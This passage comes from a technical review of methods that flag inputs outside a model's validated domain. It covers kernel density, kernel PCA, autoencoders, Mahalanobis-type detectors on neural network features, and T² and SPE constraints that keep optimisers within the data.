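In the first test, Schultz and colleagues labelled materials as inside or outside the domain from expert knowledge of chemistry alone, then chose the cut-off with the best F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted rows that belong inside, with recall, the share of inside rows that the check accepts. The best F1 ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 across six comparisons. The two classes were the same size, so accepting every row would give an F1 of 0.67.

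Reactor steels were easy to separate from copper and aluminium alloys. Materials in the data on atoms diffusing through metals were harder to separate. A cut-off strict enough that 95 percent of the accepted materials belonged to the domain also rejected 80 percent of the materials that belonged to it.

In the second test, a held-out row counted as inside the domain if the prediction was closer to the true value than the mean outcome was. The table shows the average precision over all cut-offs, minus the precision from accepting every row. Each range covers the four predictors.

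| Outcome | Rows | Inputs | Gain in average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy barrier to an atom diffusing through a metal | 408 | 25 | 0.34–0.48 |
| Embrittlement of reactor steel | 2,049 | 9 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Yield strength of steel | 312 | 15 | 0.13–0.25 |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 6,252 | 25 | 0.08–0.19 |
| Synthetic function | 3,000 | 5 | 0.21–0.34 |

Dissimilarity carried some information about error in all 20 combinations. The best F1 scores were above 0.7 in 18 of them, but this is partly an artefact of the measure. In seven combinations, the chosen cut-off accepted practically every row, and F1 was high mainly because most rows were inside to begin with.

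The third test grouped held-out rows by dissimilarity and compared each group's root-mean-square error with the error from predicting the mean. The cut-off separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of 20 combinations, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were only about ten groups to sort.

The last test measured the accuracy of the predictors' error bars. Schultz and colleagues computed these from the spread among the members of a bagged model or forest, then calibrated them on held-out data. If the error bars are accurate, errors divided by their error bars follow a standard normal distribution. A group counted as inside the domain if its distribution was closer to standard normal than that of a naive model, which always predicts the mean and uses the outcome's overall standard deviation as its error bar. A group can pass with large errors if its error bars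 are correspondingly large.

Kernel density separated the groups perfectly on all five data sets for the random forest, but in only four of 15 cases for the other predictors. It did worse than the naive baseline for two combinations of predictor and data set. For linear regression on the synthetic data, no group had acceptable error bars, so the model had no applicability domain.

The method also needs held-out rows that are unlike the training data. When the synthetic data had no distinct clusters, holding out a cluster still left similar rows in the training set, and the errors gave no usable cut-off. With the diffusion data, using more inputs, up to 1,000 instead of 25 or 50, lowered F1 by about 0.09. Computing time for the whole assessment grew roughly with the square of the number of rows.

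All these comparisons are with naive baselines, so they don't show that kernel density beats T² on the same data. But the method is already built into the 33 random-forest models that Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024) published in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*.

### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA extends the component model to curved data. It maps each input x to a much longer vector φ(x) and runs PCA on those vectors. PCA needs only their inner products, which a kernel function k(x, y) gives directly, so the software never has to compute φ(x). A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²).

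*Kernel PCA for novelty detection* (Hoffmann, 2007) uses the reconstruction error in the mapped space as the measure of novelty:

e(x) = |φ(x) − φ₀|² − (s₁² + … + s_q²)

Here φ₀ is the mean of the mapped reference data, and s₁ to s_q are the scores on the q retained components. The formula is SPE applied to φ(x). With a Gaussian kernel and no retained components, the error ranks inputs in the same order as a Gaussian density estimate. Each added component lets the model follow the shape of the data more closely. Far from all the data, every kernel value approaches zero and the error levels off at a high value, so a distant input cannot have the zero residual that ordinary PCA allows.

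The analyst sets the kernel width, the number of components and the share of reference rows to leave outside the limit. Exact kernel PCA needs a kernel value for every pair of rows, or 100 million values for 10,000 rows. *Sparse Kernel PCA for Outlier Detection* (2018) reduces the computation by expressing the components in terms of fewer rows. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), which applies kernel PCA to features inside neural networks, uses 2,000 to 5,000 landmark points instead of the full kernel matrix. Kernel PCA also lacks the simple variable contributions of ordinary PCA, because a residual in the mapped space doesn't divide neatly among the original variables.

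### Autoencoders and inputs they reconstruct too well

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input to a few numbers, called latent coordinates, and then rebuilds the input from them. The latent coordinates correspond to PCA scores. The reconstruction error |x − h(g(x))|², where g is the encoder and h the decoder, is the nonlinear counterpart of SPE. The analyst chooses the number of latent coordinates, the layers and the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. Training takes more data and computing than PCA, and the result depends on the random starting weights.

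The method relies on the network rebuilding unfamiliar inputs badly. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this can fail far outside the data, and they start with ordinary PCA. Take any input of the form

x = x̄ + c₁p₁ + … + c_A p_A

The loadings are orthogonal and have length one, so the scores of x are c₁ to c_A and the component model reconstructs x exactly. SPE is therefore zero however large the c values are. For example, moving input B in the three-input process from (3, 3, 3) to (30, 30, 30) leaves SPE at zero but raises T² from 10.4 to 1,038, so only T² flags the new point.

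A fully trained linear autoencoder can miss inputs far from the training data just as PCA can, because it learns the same directions. Many nonlinear autoencoders have nearly the same problem because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves linearly and may keep reconstructing inputs well as they move farther from the data.

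Bouman and Heskes trained small networks to reconstruct two-dimensional data, with 100 points per cluster or curve. For a single cluster, a ReLU network reconstructed some inputs far outside the data better than many inputs within it. Networks trained on a noisy version of the curve x₂ = x₁² had even larger regions of low error outside the data. Sigmoid units, which level off at high and low values, avoided the problem for the single cluster. But with two clusters, both types of network had an area of low error in the gap between them, much like the empty middle of a single ellipse drawn around both.

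They found similar failures with images of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder with two latent coordinates on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched the latent space for images that the autoencoder rebuilt well. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, rebuilt a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error for any training image was 1.61.

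Bouman and Heskes had to search for these images, so the experiments don't show how often a real input would be missed. The failures depended on the digits and the random seed. Sometimes a region of low error vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. An autoencoder can therefore do well on a set of known anomalies and still miss others. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the latent space for such inputs before relying on the network.

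Adding T² on the latent coordinates would help detect inputs far outside the data, but it can miss inputs between clusters because a single ellipse can also cover the space between them. Nearest neighbours or density in the latent space could catch some of these. Bouman and Heskes caution that these methods can also fail, because an unfamiliar input can have the same latent coordinates as normal data.

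### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on sample size. A few dozen rows can be enough to estimate one mean and one covariance matrix, or several means with a shared covariance if the groups are known. Fitting a separate model to each cluster requires enough rows in every cluster, as the example with 10 rows per grade shows. With a few hundred rows and a handful of variables, nearest neighbours is a good first alternative because it has few settings and handles irregular shapes. Kernel density is also practical at that size if the analyst checks how much the flags change with the bandwidth.

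With hundreds of correlated variables, it's usually better to fit a component model first and apply a nearest-neighbour or density check to the scores, keeping SPE as a second check. Kernel PCA and autoencoders are worth considering when the data follow a curve that a few separate linear models can't approximate. An autoencoder also needs enough data to train it and test it for the failures above.

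The method that looks best on a plot may still produce distances that do not follow the predictor's errors. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) judges such measures by whether they follow those errors.

Operators who have to act on a flag also need to know what caused it. Separate component models give contributions for each variable, and a nearest-neighbour check can list the most similar known cases, which a chemist may find more informative than a score. Density estimates and autoencoders usually need a second calculation to explain a flag. In the two-grade example, a point in the empty middle has overall T² contributions of zero, but comparing it with either grade shows that both variables are three standard deviations from their usual values.

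## Applying the two distances to the features inside a neural network

The methods so far assume that each variable means the same thing in every input, as a temperature or a concentration does. But a given pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. So for images and text, analysts usually calculate the two distances from a trained network's internal values instead of the raw input.

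### From raw inputs to feature vectors

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the covariance matrix for such images would have about 23 billion entries. Even if a computer could handle that, the distances would have little to do with what an image shows. Shifting a photograph of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel, but the picture still shows the same stripes. The distances can also be small for an unfamiliar image. The average of many varied photographs is close to a grey blur, so a blank grey image can have a low T² and a low SPE, like a point in the empty middle between two clusters.

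Computers store text as a sequence of arbitrary numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word. Adding a word at the start shifts every later word. Changing "now" to "not" alters only one number but can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

More elaborate models of raw images also have trouble detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained networks of several sizes to estimate the probability density of celebrity face photographs. The networks that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at separating them from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

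A trained classifier provides a more useful description. It passes the input through a series of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The final layer receives a list called the feature vector, which has 768 numbers in ViT-B, a common image network. It computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those numbers. Because the final layer can only form weighted sums, training pushes the earlier layers to produce similar features for images of the same class, wherever the object appears in the frame.

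### Distance to the nearest class

Lee and colleagues introduced the standard feature-space version of T² in 2018. It is the shared-covariance check from the previous section, with one cluster for each class. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the calculation:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record each feature vector z.
2. Average the vectors in each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
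3. Subtract from each vector its own class mean, and estimate one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
4. For a new input, calculate (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for every class and keep the smallest value.
5. Flag the input if this value exceeds a limit, usually one that 95 percent of held-out ordinary inputs stay below.

The check doesn't change the network or its predictions. With a small reference set, Σ may need shrinkage. For a network that predicts a number instead of a class, the check can use a single mean, which gives the ordinary T² with every component kept. *pytorch-ood* (Kirchheim, Langer and Ortmeier, 2026) provides a library for detecting unfamiliar inputs to PyTorch networks.

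Researchers usually test such a detector on ordinary inputs and outside inputs, which come from a different population. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random outside input as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Many also report the share of outside inputs that the gate passes when it passes 95 percent of ordinary ones.

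Lee and colleagues' detector works well on some networks and badly on others. Müller and Hein tested it on two networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using outside images from NINCO, a collection of images from other classes. SwinV2-B classified 87.1 percent of ImageNet images correctly, but the detector missed 58.2 percent of the outside images when applied to it. A version of ViT-B classified 84.5 percent correctly, and the detector missed 31.3 percent.

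Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length (norm) of the feature vectors. If the features followed the normal distributions that the method assumes, vectors of 1,024 numbers would all have nearly the same length. In SwinV2-B, the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. Longer vectors tended to get larger distances whether or not the image was ordinary, so outside images with short vectors passed. Black or single-colour images often have short vectors, so the detector can miss even those.

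Suppose a class has its mean at (10, 0), with the first feature spread evenly from 4 to 16 and the second normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An outside image with features (1, 1) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 7.8, which is within the 99 percent limit of 9.2 for normally distributed features, although its vector points in a very different direction from the class mean. Mahalanobis++ first divides every feature vector by its length. The outside image becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the standard deviation of the second feature among ordinary images falls to about 0.12. On that feature alone, the outside image is nearly six standard deviations from the class mean.

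Rescaling consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks, but unit length isn't always best. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divide each vector by its length raised to a power β, so a β of 0 leaves the vector unchanged and 1 gives unit length. The best β depended on both the network and the data set. They choose it from the ordinary features alone, which typically worked better than fixing it at 0 or 1.

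*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also uses the distances to the other classes. An ordinary image is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, whereas an outside image tends to be fairly far from all of them. With ten classes, for example, squared distances of 20 to one class and 200 to the other nine have a variance of 2,916. If the nearest class is at 100 instead, the variance falls to 900. MahaVar subtracts α times this variance from the smallest Mahalanobis++ distance, so a low variance makes an input look more unusual.

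The table shows the AUROC for each method in percent. The ImageNet column averages three networks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, original features | 88.1 | 66.9 | 80.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| MahaVar | 91.1 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.8 | 78.4 | 83.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from rescaling. The variance on its own has an AUROC of only 59.9 percent on ImageNet. Adding it to Mahalanobis++ gained about 1.2 points with ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.3 with ViT-B. Kim and Yoon attribute the smaller gain to ViT-B having only 768 features, because 1,000 class means can all be equally far apart only with at least 999.

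They also tuned α on outside images. For ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the AUROC on those images from 92.8 to 89.3 percent, so an analyst without suitable outside images could easily choose a poor value. A ratio that doesn't need α did about as well on ResNet-50, at 88.4 percent compared with 88.2.

### Reconstruction error in feature space

The analyst can compute SPE in the same way, after fitting PCA to the feature vectors of the training inputs. This simple version often works badly. In tests by Shen, Fang and colleagues (*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026), it had an AUROC of 74.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 57.4 percent on ImageNet, compared with 95.9 and 88.1 percent for Mahalanobis++.

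Vector length also causes problems for PCA, which subtracts the mean of the ordinary features from every new vector. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that outside vectors often have quite different lengths, so the subtraction leaves them off-centre and distorts their residuals. They divide each vector by its length and then apply kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel.

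ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, so the full kernel matrix would have about 1.6 trillion entries. Fang and colleagues approximate it in two ways. One replaces the kernel with random cosine functions and runs ordinary PCA on their values. The other compares each image with a limited number of landmark images, chosen mostly near the edge of the training data. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the better of two kernel PCA detectors reached 93.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 87.5 percent on ImageNet, much closer to the Mahalanobis++ results.

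ViM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the residual with the classifier's output. It rescales the length of the residual and uses it as the score of an extra, "unfamiliar" class. It then converts all the class scores to probabilities, and the probability of the extra class measures how unusual the input is. In Kim and Yoon's tests, ViM had an AUROC of 85.9 percent on ImageNet and 79.2 percent on CIFAR-100, lower than Mahalanobis++ on both.

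### Weighting the residual by its covariance

Plain SPE gives every direction of the residual the same weight, even though ordinary inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, correct for this. They train a small autoencoder to reconstruct the feature vectors of ordinary inputs, calculate the residual r for each, and estimate the covariance matrix Σ_r of the residuals. Their measure is

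rᵀ Σ_r⁻¹ r

and they suggest a limit at the 95th percentile of held-out ordinary inputs. The method requires no class labels.

Suppose the residuals of ordinary inputs have a variance of 9 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An outside input that deviates by 1 in the second direction adds only 1 to SPE, which averages 9.1 for ordinary inputs. It adds 10 to the weighted measure, which divides the squared residual in each direction by the variance in that direction and averages 2 for ordinary inputs.

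Di Salvo and colleagues tested MaRS on features from a general-purpose image network that they had not retrained on medical images. The ordinary data were adult chest X-rays, images of skin lesions that do not arise from pigment cells, and cell images from the MIDOG collection of tissue slides. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Outside data | PCA residual | Autoencoder, plain SPE | Mahalanobis++ | MaRS |
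|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells imaged with other devices | 92.1 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| Cells from other cancers or species | 82.9 | 77.8 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Cells from unrelated medical tests | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Children's chest X-rays | 92.9 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Pigment-cell skin lesions | 57.3 | 50.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Average | 85.0 | 81.6 | 85.3 | 86.0 |

Weighting the residual raised the autoencoder's average by more than four points. The weighted version beats Mahalanobis++ by only 0.7 points overall, and Mahalanobis++ is very slightly ahead on two of the five comparisons. Di Salvo and colleagues report that the overall difference is statistically significant, based on three runs of each comparison. But Mahalanobis++ gives the same result every time, so these are not 15 independent comparisons. On skin lesions, every method in the table is close to chance. ViM averaged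 only 57.4 percent across the same five comparisons, using a simple classifier the researchers trained on the features.

To find out why weighting helped, Di Salvo and colleagues examined the residuals of the MIDOG cells and of breast cells from one of the unrelated tests. Fewer than a third of the directions held over 90 percent of the residual variance in ordinary data. For each direction, they divided the mean squared residual of the outside cells by that of the ordinary cells. The average ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. The outside cells therefore deviated most, relative to ordinary variation, in the directions that plain SPE is least sensitive to.

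This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one pair of data sets. Plain SPE already separated the unrelated cells almost perfectly, so the ratio doesn't show why MaRS did better on the harder groups.

Evidence from other networks is mixed. Janiak and colleagues recalculated the class-wise distance using only some of the directions in feature space. For one version of ViT, detection was best when they used mainly the low-variance directions, while some other networks needed only a few of the high-variance ones. Li and colleagues, using features from ResNet-50, gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. Detection on ImageNet improved at every step, the opposite of what MaRS would suggest. Dividing by a small variance can amplify a useful signal or variation unrelated to whether an input is foreign.

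MaRS also needs different preprocessing. Many networks end with a normalisation step that evens out the size of the features. This step improved Mahalanobis++ and the PCA residual but made MaRS worse, because it removed some of the differences in variance that its weighting relies on.

### When the ranking changes

The best detector depends on the data set and the network layer. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 23 detectors on ten data sets. Its own method, PRISM, rescales the feature vectors from several layers to unit length and joins them into one vector, which PCA reduces to 512 components. PRISM then combines T² and SPE by multiplying the class-wise Mahalanobis distance within those components by the squared length of the residual.

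The table shows the AUROC in percent on four of the ten data sets: photographs, tissue cells, surgical video from inside the body, and food-grade material in an industrial inspection system. The multi-layer version of Lee and colleagues' detector calculates a distance at each layer and uses outside examples to weight the distances.

| Detector | ImageNet photographs | MIDOG cells | Surgical video | Food inspection |
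|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 89.8 | 78.1 | 73.7 | 89.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 89.9 | 80.7 | 71.7 | 90.5 |
| PCA residual | 84.2 | 80.9 | 76.4 | 54.7 |
| ViM | 85.5 | 79.1 | 64.5 | 84.7 |
| Lee and colleagues, several layers | 54.4 | 96.9 | 98.5 | 87.6 |
| PRISM | 90.0 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 90.1 |

Lee and colleagues' multi-layer detector is the best of the six on both medical data sets but barely better than chance on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues found that the detector's layer weights changed with the outside examples. Early layers got the most weight for tissue cells, middle layers for surgical video, and late layers for photographs. Even two collections of outside photographs led to different weights.

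Whether T² or SPE works better depends on the data. Krumpl and colleagues tested the two distances in PRISM separately. On ImageNet, the distance within the components had an AUROC of 89.9 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for the residual. On the medical data sets, the residual was better, at 95.7 percent compared with 91.4 percent. Multiplying the two gave the best average over photographs, medical images and industrial images, but was slightly worse than the residual alone on medical data. Unlike separate limits, a product also allows a very small value of one distance to hide a large value of the other.

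A detector's performance also depends on the network's architecture. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, ASH-S, which removes a network's weaker internal signals and rescales the rest, was among the best detectors on ResNet-50. On Swin-B its AUROC was 23.2 percent, meaning it usually rated ordinary images as more unusual than images from outside the training distribution.

Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Krumpl and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both tested the original Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet with ResNet-50, but the first group got 89.8 percent and the second got 58.5 percent. They used different outside images, and their trained copies of the network may also have differed.

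### Features that leave out what makes an input foreign

Li and colleagues argue that all of these methods have a more basic problem. A classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, and its training doesn't require it to learn what separates them from anything else. Distance in feature space shows whether an input has unusual features, which doesn't establish whether it comes from a different population.

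In one experiment, a small network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and was then tested on pictures of dogs. Features that separate a cat from a truck don't need to separate a cat from a dog, and the two animals' features largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7 percent, where 50 percent is chance. Lowering the limit can't fix this, because the check would flag cats and dogs at nearly the same rate.

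To estimate how much error would remain whichever distance was used, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ordinary and outside features. A real detector would not have the outside examples. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet images from the hardest outside images. Its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect even with the largest network they tried, which had learned from images collected across the internet. They treat this shortfall as the minimum for any detector that uses the same features, but it is only an estimate, since a classifier with a curved boundary might do better.

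Li and colleagues' second argument concerns features that do contain the necessary information. They ran PCA on ordinary and outside features together and kept the number of components that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC, which raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. But components chosen for one collection of outside images made detection worse on two others, one of textures and one of plants and animals. Tamura and Tsujita similarly found that the best number of components for the simulated chemical plant depended on the fault. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of foreign input to expect therefore can't choose the best components in advance.

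### Adding layers or outside examples

One remedy is to use features from more layers, since early layers contain information about colour and texture that the final features may have lost. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the Mahalanobis distance over several blocks of layers, including all 12 in a version of ViT-B, and reports that in deeper networks this gives a better signal than the last layer alone.

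PRISM uses features from other layers as well as the last. Compared with Mahalanobis++, it raised the average AUROC on three medical data sets from 84.1 to 94.9 percent, without using any outside examples. The final features had therefore left out information that was still present elsewhere in the network. On ImageNet, however, PRISM gained only 0.1 points. Many of its remaining errors there involved outside objects that looked like an ImageNet class or took up a small part of an otherwise familiar scene, and adding layers doesn't help if none of them separates such images from familiar ones.

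The other reply is outlier exposure, which trains the network with outside examples, usually by teaching it to give each one equal probabilities for all classes. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most collections of outside images but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they used in training. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects under changed conditions, such as noisy images, and worse predictions on the inputs a gate accepts could outweigh the better detection.

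Shen and colleagues' method, RecOE, changes the features instead. It learns one set of components for ordinary features and another for outside features, and adjusts the network so that each set reconstructs its own group well and the other group badly. It scores each input by the reconstruction error from the ordinary components minus the error from the outside ones. On ImageNet, RecOE reached an AUROC of 91.1 percent, against 88.1 for Mahalanobis++ and 81.6 for ordinary outlier exposure. The gain came from outside images that resembled the ordinary ones, where RecOE reached 88.5 percent and Mahalanobis++ 81.5. On more distant images, RecOE was about one point behind.

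Shen and colleagues also tried leaving the network unchanged and learning only the two sets of components. This version's AUROC was 88.2 percent, nearly the same as that of Mahalanobis++, which uses no outside examples. This supports Li and colleagues' first argument, because the outside examples helped much more when the network's features were trained on them. But that training also raised the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.7 to 75.7 percent, so part of the gain may reflect a better classifier.

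Outside examples work best when they resemble the foreign inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "outside" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as outside, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

In a harder version of their test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ordinary data and 800 others as outside examples. RecOE's AUROC was 80.8 percent, five points below that of ordinary outlier exposure, but it missed 63.6 percent of outside images at the usual limit, compared with 69.2 percent for ordinary outlier exposure. A developer who trains with outside examples should therefore reserve at least one quite different kind of outside input for testing. Otherwise, the test may show only that the detector recognises the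 examples it was trained on.

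## Keeping an optimiser inside the validated region

The gates described so far check inputs that come from a plant, a laboratory or a camera. Engineers also use learned models to choose inputs, such as the furnace settings with the lowest predicted failure rate. An optimiser is a program that searches for these settings, and it may compare thousands of candidates before it returns the one with the best prediction. The model is more likely to make a large error at that input than at an ordinary one.

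### Why chosen inputs are riskier

Suppose 1,000 candidate settings are equally good, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. On average, the prediction for a randomly chosen candidate is right, but the highest prediction is too high by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error (2.5 with 100 candidates), because the predictions differ only in their errors. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) calls this excess the "selection tax" and shows that it can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Real candidates differ in quality, which usually makes the excess smaller.

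Testing the model on random inputs gives little protection. If the model badly overestimates one candidate in 1,000, a test on 100 random candidates misses the problem about 90 percent of the time. A pool of 1,000 candidates has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such candidate, and the search will pick it if the error ranks it first.

A model's largest errors often lie outside its training data, where no measurements correct the fitted trend. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) describes how an optimiser tends to select designs that are rare or absent in the training data because the model's errors make them look better than they are. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) states that errors also build up over the steps of a gradient-based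 search as it moves away from the data.

In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict critics' scores for wines from chemical measurements, then searched for the composition with the highest predicted score. The result combined high acidity with a high pH, although more acidic wines normally have a lower pH.

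### Maximising a prediction within both limits

The remedy is to make the limits part of the search. For the three-input process, with each input allowed to range up to four standard deviations from its mean, the problem is

maximise f(x)

subject to T² ≤ 7.33, SPE ≤ 1.84 and −4 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 4 for each input

where f(x) is the model's prediction. Suppose first that the prediction is 10 + 2t, where t is the score on the retained component. The score is the sum of the inputs divided by √3, so the ranges alone allow a t of 6.93. Since T² = t²/2.6, the T² limit lowers the maximum to √(2.6 × 7.33), or 4.37.

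Now suppose the prediction is 10 + 3x₁ − 3x₂. The best direction raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount, which leaves T² at zero. With x₃ at its mean, SPE is 2x₁², so the SPE limit of 1.84 keeps x₁ from exceeding √(1.84/2), or 0.96.

| Prediction | Limits | Best input | Predicted value | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 2t | Ranges only | (4, 4, 4) | 23.9 | 18.5 | 0 |
| 10 + 2t | Ranges, T² and SPE | (2.52, 2.52, 2.52) | 18.7 | 7.33 | 0 |
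| 10 + 3x₁ − 3x₂ | Ranges only | (4, −4, 0) | 34 | 0 | 32 |
| 10 + 3x₁ − 3x₂ | Ranges, T² and SPE | (0.96, −0.96, 0) | 15.8 | 0 | 1.84 |

The first optimum would stay at 23.9 without the T² limit, and the second would stay at 34 without the SPE limit. Both constrained optima lie exactly on a limit, which is common when the model predicts further improvement beyond it. A limit that is slightly too loose therefore affects the chosen input directly, but would affect only a few of the inputs arriving from a plant.

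The limits on T² and squared prediction error no longer correspond to a false-alarm rate during optimisation, because the optimiser's candidates are not a random sample of ordinary inputs. Predictions for the selected candidates still tend to be too optimistic even within the limits, because the search can find points there where the model's errors are most favourable.

### Extrapolation control in JMP

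*A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) describes a distance limit for the prediction profiler in JMP, a statistics package. The profiler shows how a prediction changes as the user moves each input's slider. By default, it restricts each continuous input only to its range in the data, so users can easily reach combinations that violate the correlations between inputs. With the new control, the profiler can either warn the user or block those regions.

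For least-squares linear models, the method limits leverage to the largest value in the training data, or to two or three times the average. For other models, it uses a regularised T² with a shrunken covariance matrix. Schäfer and Strimmer's formula gives the amount of shrinkage from the data.

This T² keeps every direction, so it also detects the broken correlations that would otherwise appear in SPE. In the three-input process, for example, a shrinkage weight of 0.1 lowers the correlations from 0.8 to 0.72. Input C, (1.5, −1.5, 0), then has a T² of 16.1, compared with 22.5 without shrinkage.

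The limit is the mean of the training T² values plus three standard deviations. With a large reference set, the limit in this example would be about 8.7, so C would still exceed it. The false-alarm rate varies with the number of variables. Without shrinkage, the rule would flag about 1.6 percent of normally distributed inputs with three variables and 0.7 percent with 20.

The profiler's earlier optimiser could handle only linear constraints, but this limit is curved. Ash and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the better candidates it has found.

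The regularised T² was tested on simulated data with known correlations. In each simulation, a test point moved in steps from the centre of the data to a corner of the accepted ranges for the two most correlated variables. A point counted as extrapolation if less than 5 percent of the true population would have a T² at least as large. Over 100 repetitions of each scenario with continuous variables, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 5 percent of the points that were not extrapolation. It often missed mild extrapolation, though less often with more training rows. Detection was good even with 20 variables and 20 rows, where ordinary T² is undefined, but poor with 100 variables and far fewer rows than variables.

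Ash and colleagues consider it desirable to flag fewer inputs when data are scarce, because correlations in a small sample may be accidental. This avoids needless warnings, but it is a drawback when the limit has to restrain an optimiser, because it gives the search more freedom when the small training set also makes the predictor less reliable.

Their first real example is a linear model of disease progression in 442 diabetes patients. When they maximised the prediction without a limit, the optimised input had a leverage of 8.62, while the largest in the training data was 0.18. It combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL. The standard error for a new measurement at that input, from the variance formula for linear regression, is 3.1 times the noise standard deviation, compared with 1.09 times for the most extreme training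 row.

The second example uses 6,253 production runs of steel drive shafts made from metal powder. If the surface is pitted, the company must scrap the whole run. Ash and colleagues trained a neural network to predict failure and shrinkage, then searched for settings that minimised both, with and without the constraint. The constrained settings were consistent with the correlations in the data and scored practically the same as the unconstrained ones. But both scores are the network's own predictions, and the example includes no new production runs at either setting, so it doesn't show which settings would lead to fewer failures.

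### Do the limits lead to better settings?

Shi and colleagues used seven mathematical functions with known minimum values. They generated ten noisy data sets from each function and fitted three types of predictor to each set, which gave 210 problems. They then minimised each prediction with and without various limits, and calculated the function's true value at the point they found.

A Mahalanobis limit, equivalent to T² with every component kept, reduced the average gap to the true minimum by 46.2 percent. It improved the result in 159 problems and worsened it in 36. An SPE limit reduced the average gap by 21.3 percent, improving the result in 95 problems and worsening it in 74. The SPE model kept all but one component and had no T² limit, so it restricted movement in only one direction. Shi and colleagues didn't test T² and SPE limits together.

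The best method was an isolation forest, which reduced the gap by 73.0 percent. It repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen variable. Unusual points tend to end up alone after only a few splits, so the constraint excludes regions where points are isolated quickly.

The Mahalanobis limit still didn't make weak predictors useful. The neural networks explained less than half the variance in held-out data. On six of the seven functions, choosing the training row with the best observed outcome gave a better average result than using the networks with the limit.

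The test also favours staying near the centre of the training data, because Shi and colleagues centred the data on the true minimum. In a second set of problems, they removed the rows closest to that minimum, but a single ellipse still covers the resulting hole. Neither set tests what happens when the best input lies outside the limits.

### Running a component model backwards

Process engineers have used component models to choose operating conditions since the 1990s. *Product design through multivariate statistical analysis of process data* (Jaeckle and MacGregor, 1998) describes how to invert a model of existing products to find conditions for making a new product with specified qualities. Jaeckle and MacGregor later applied the method to two industrial polymerisation processes.

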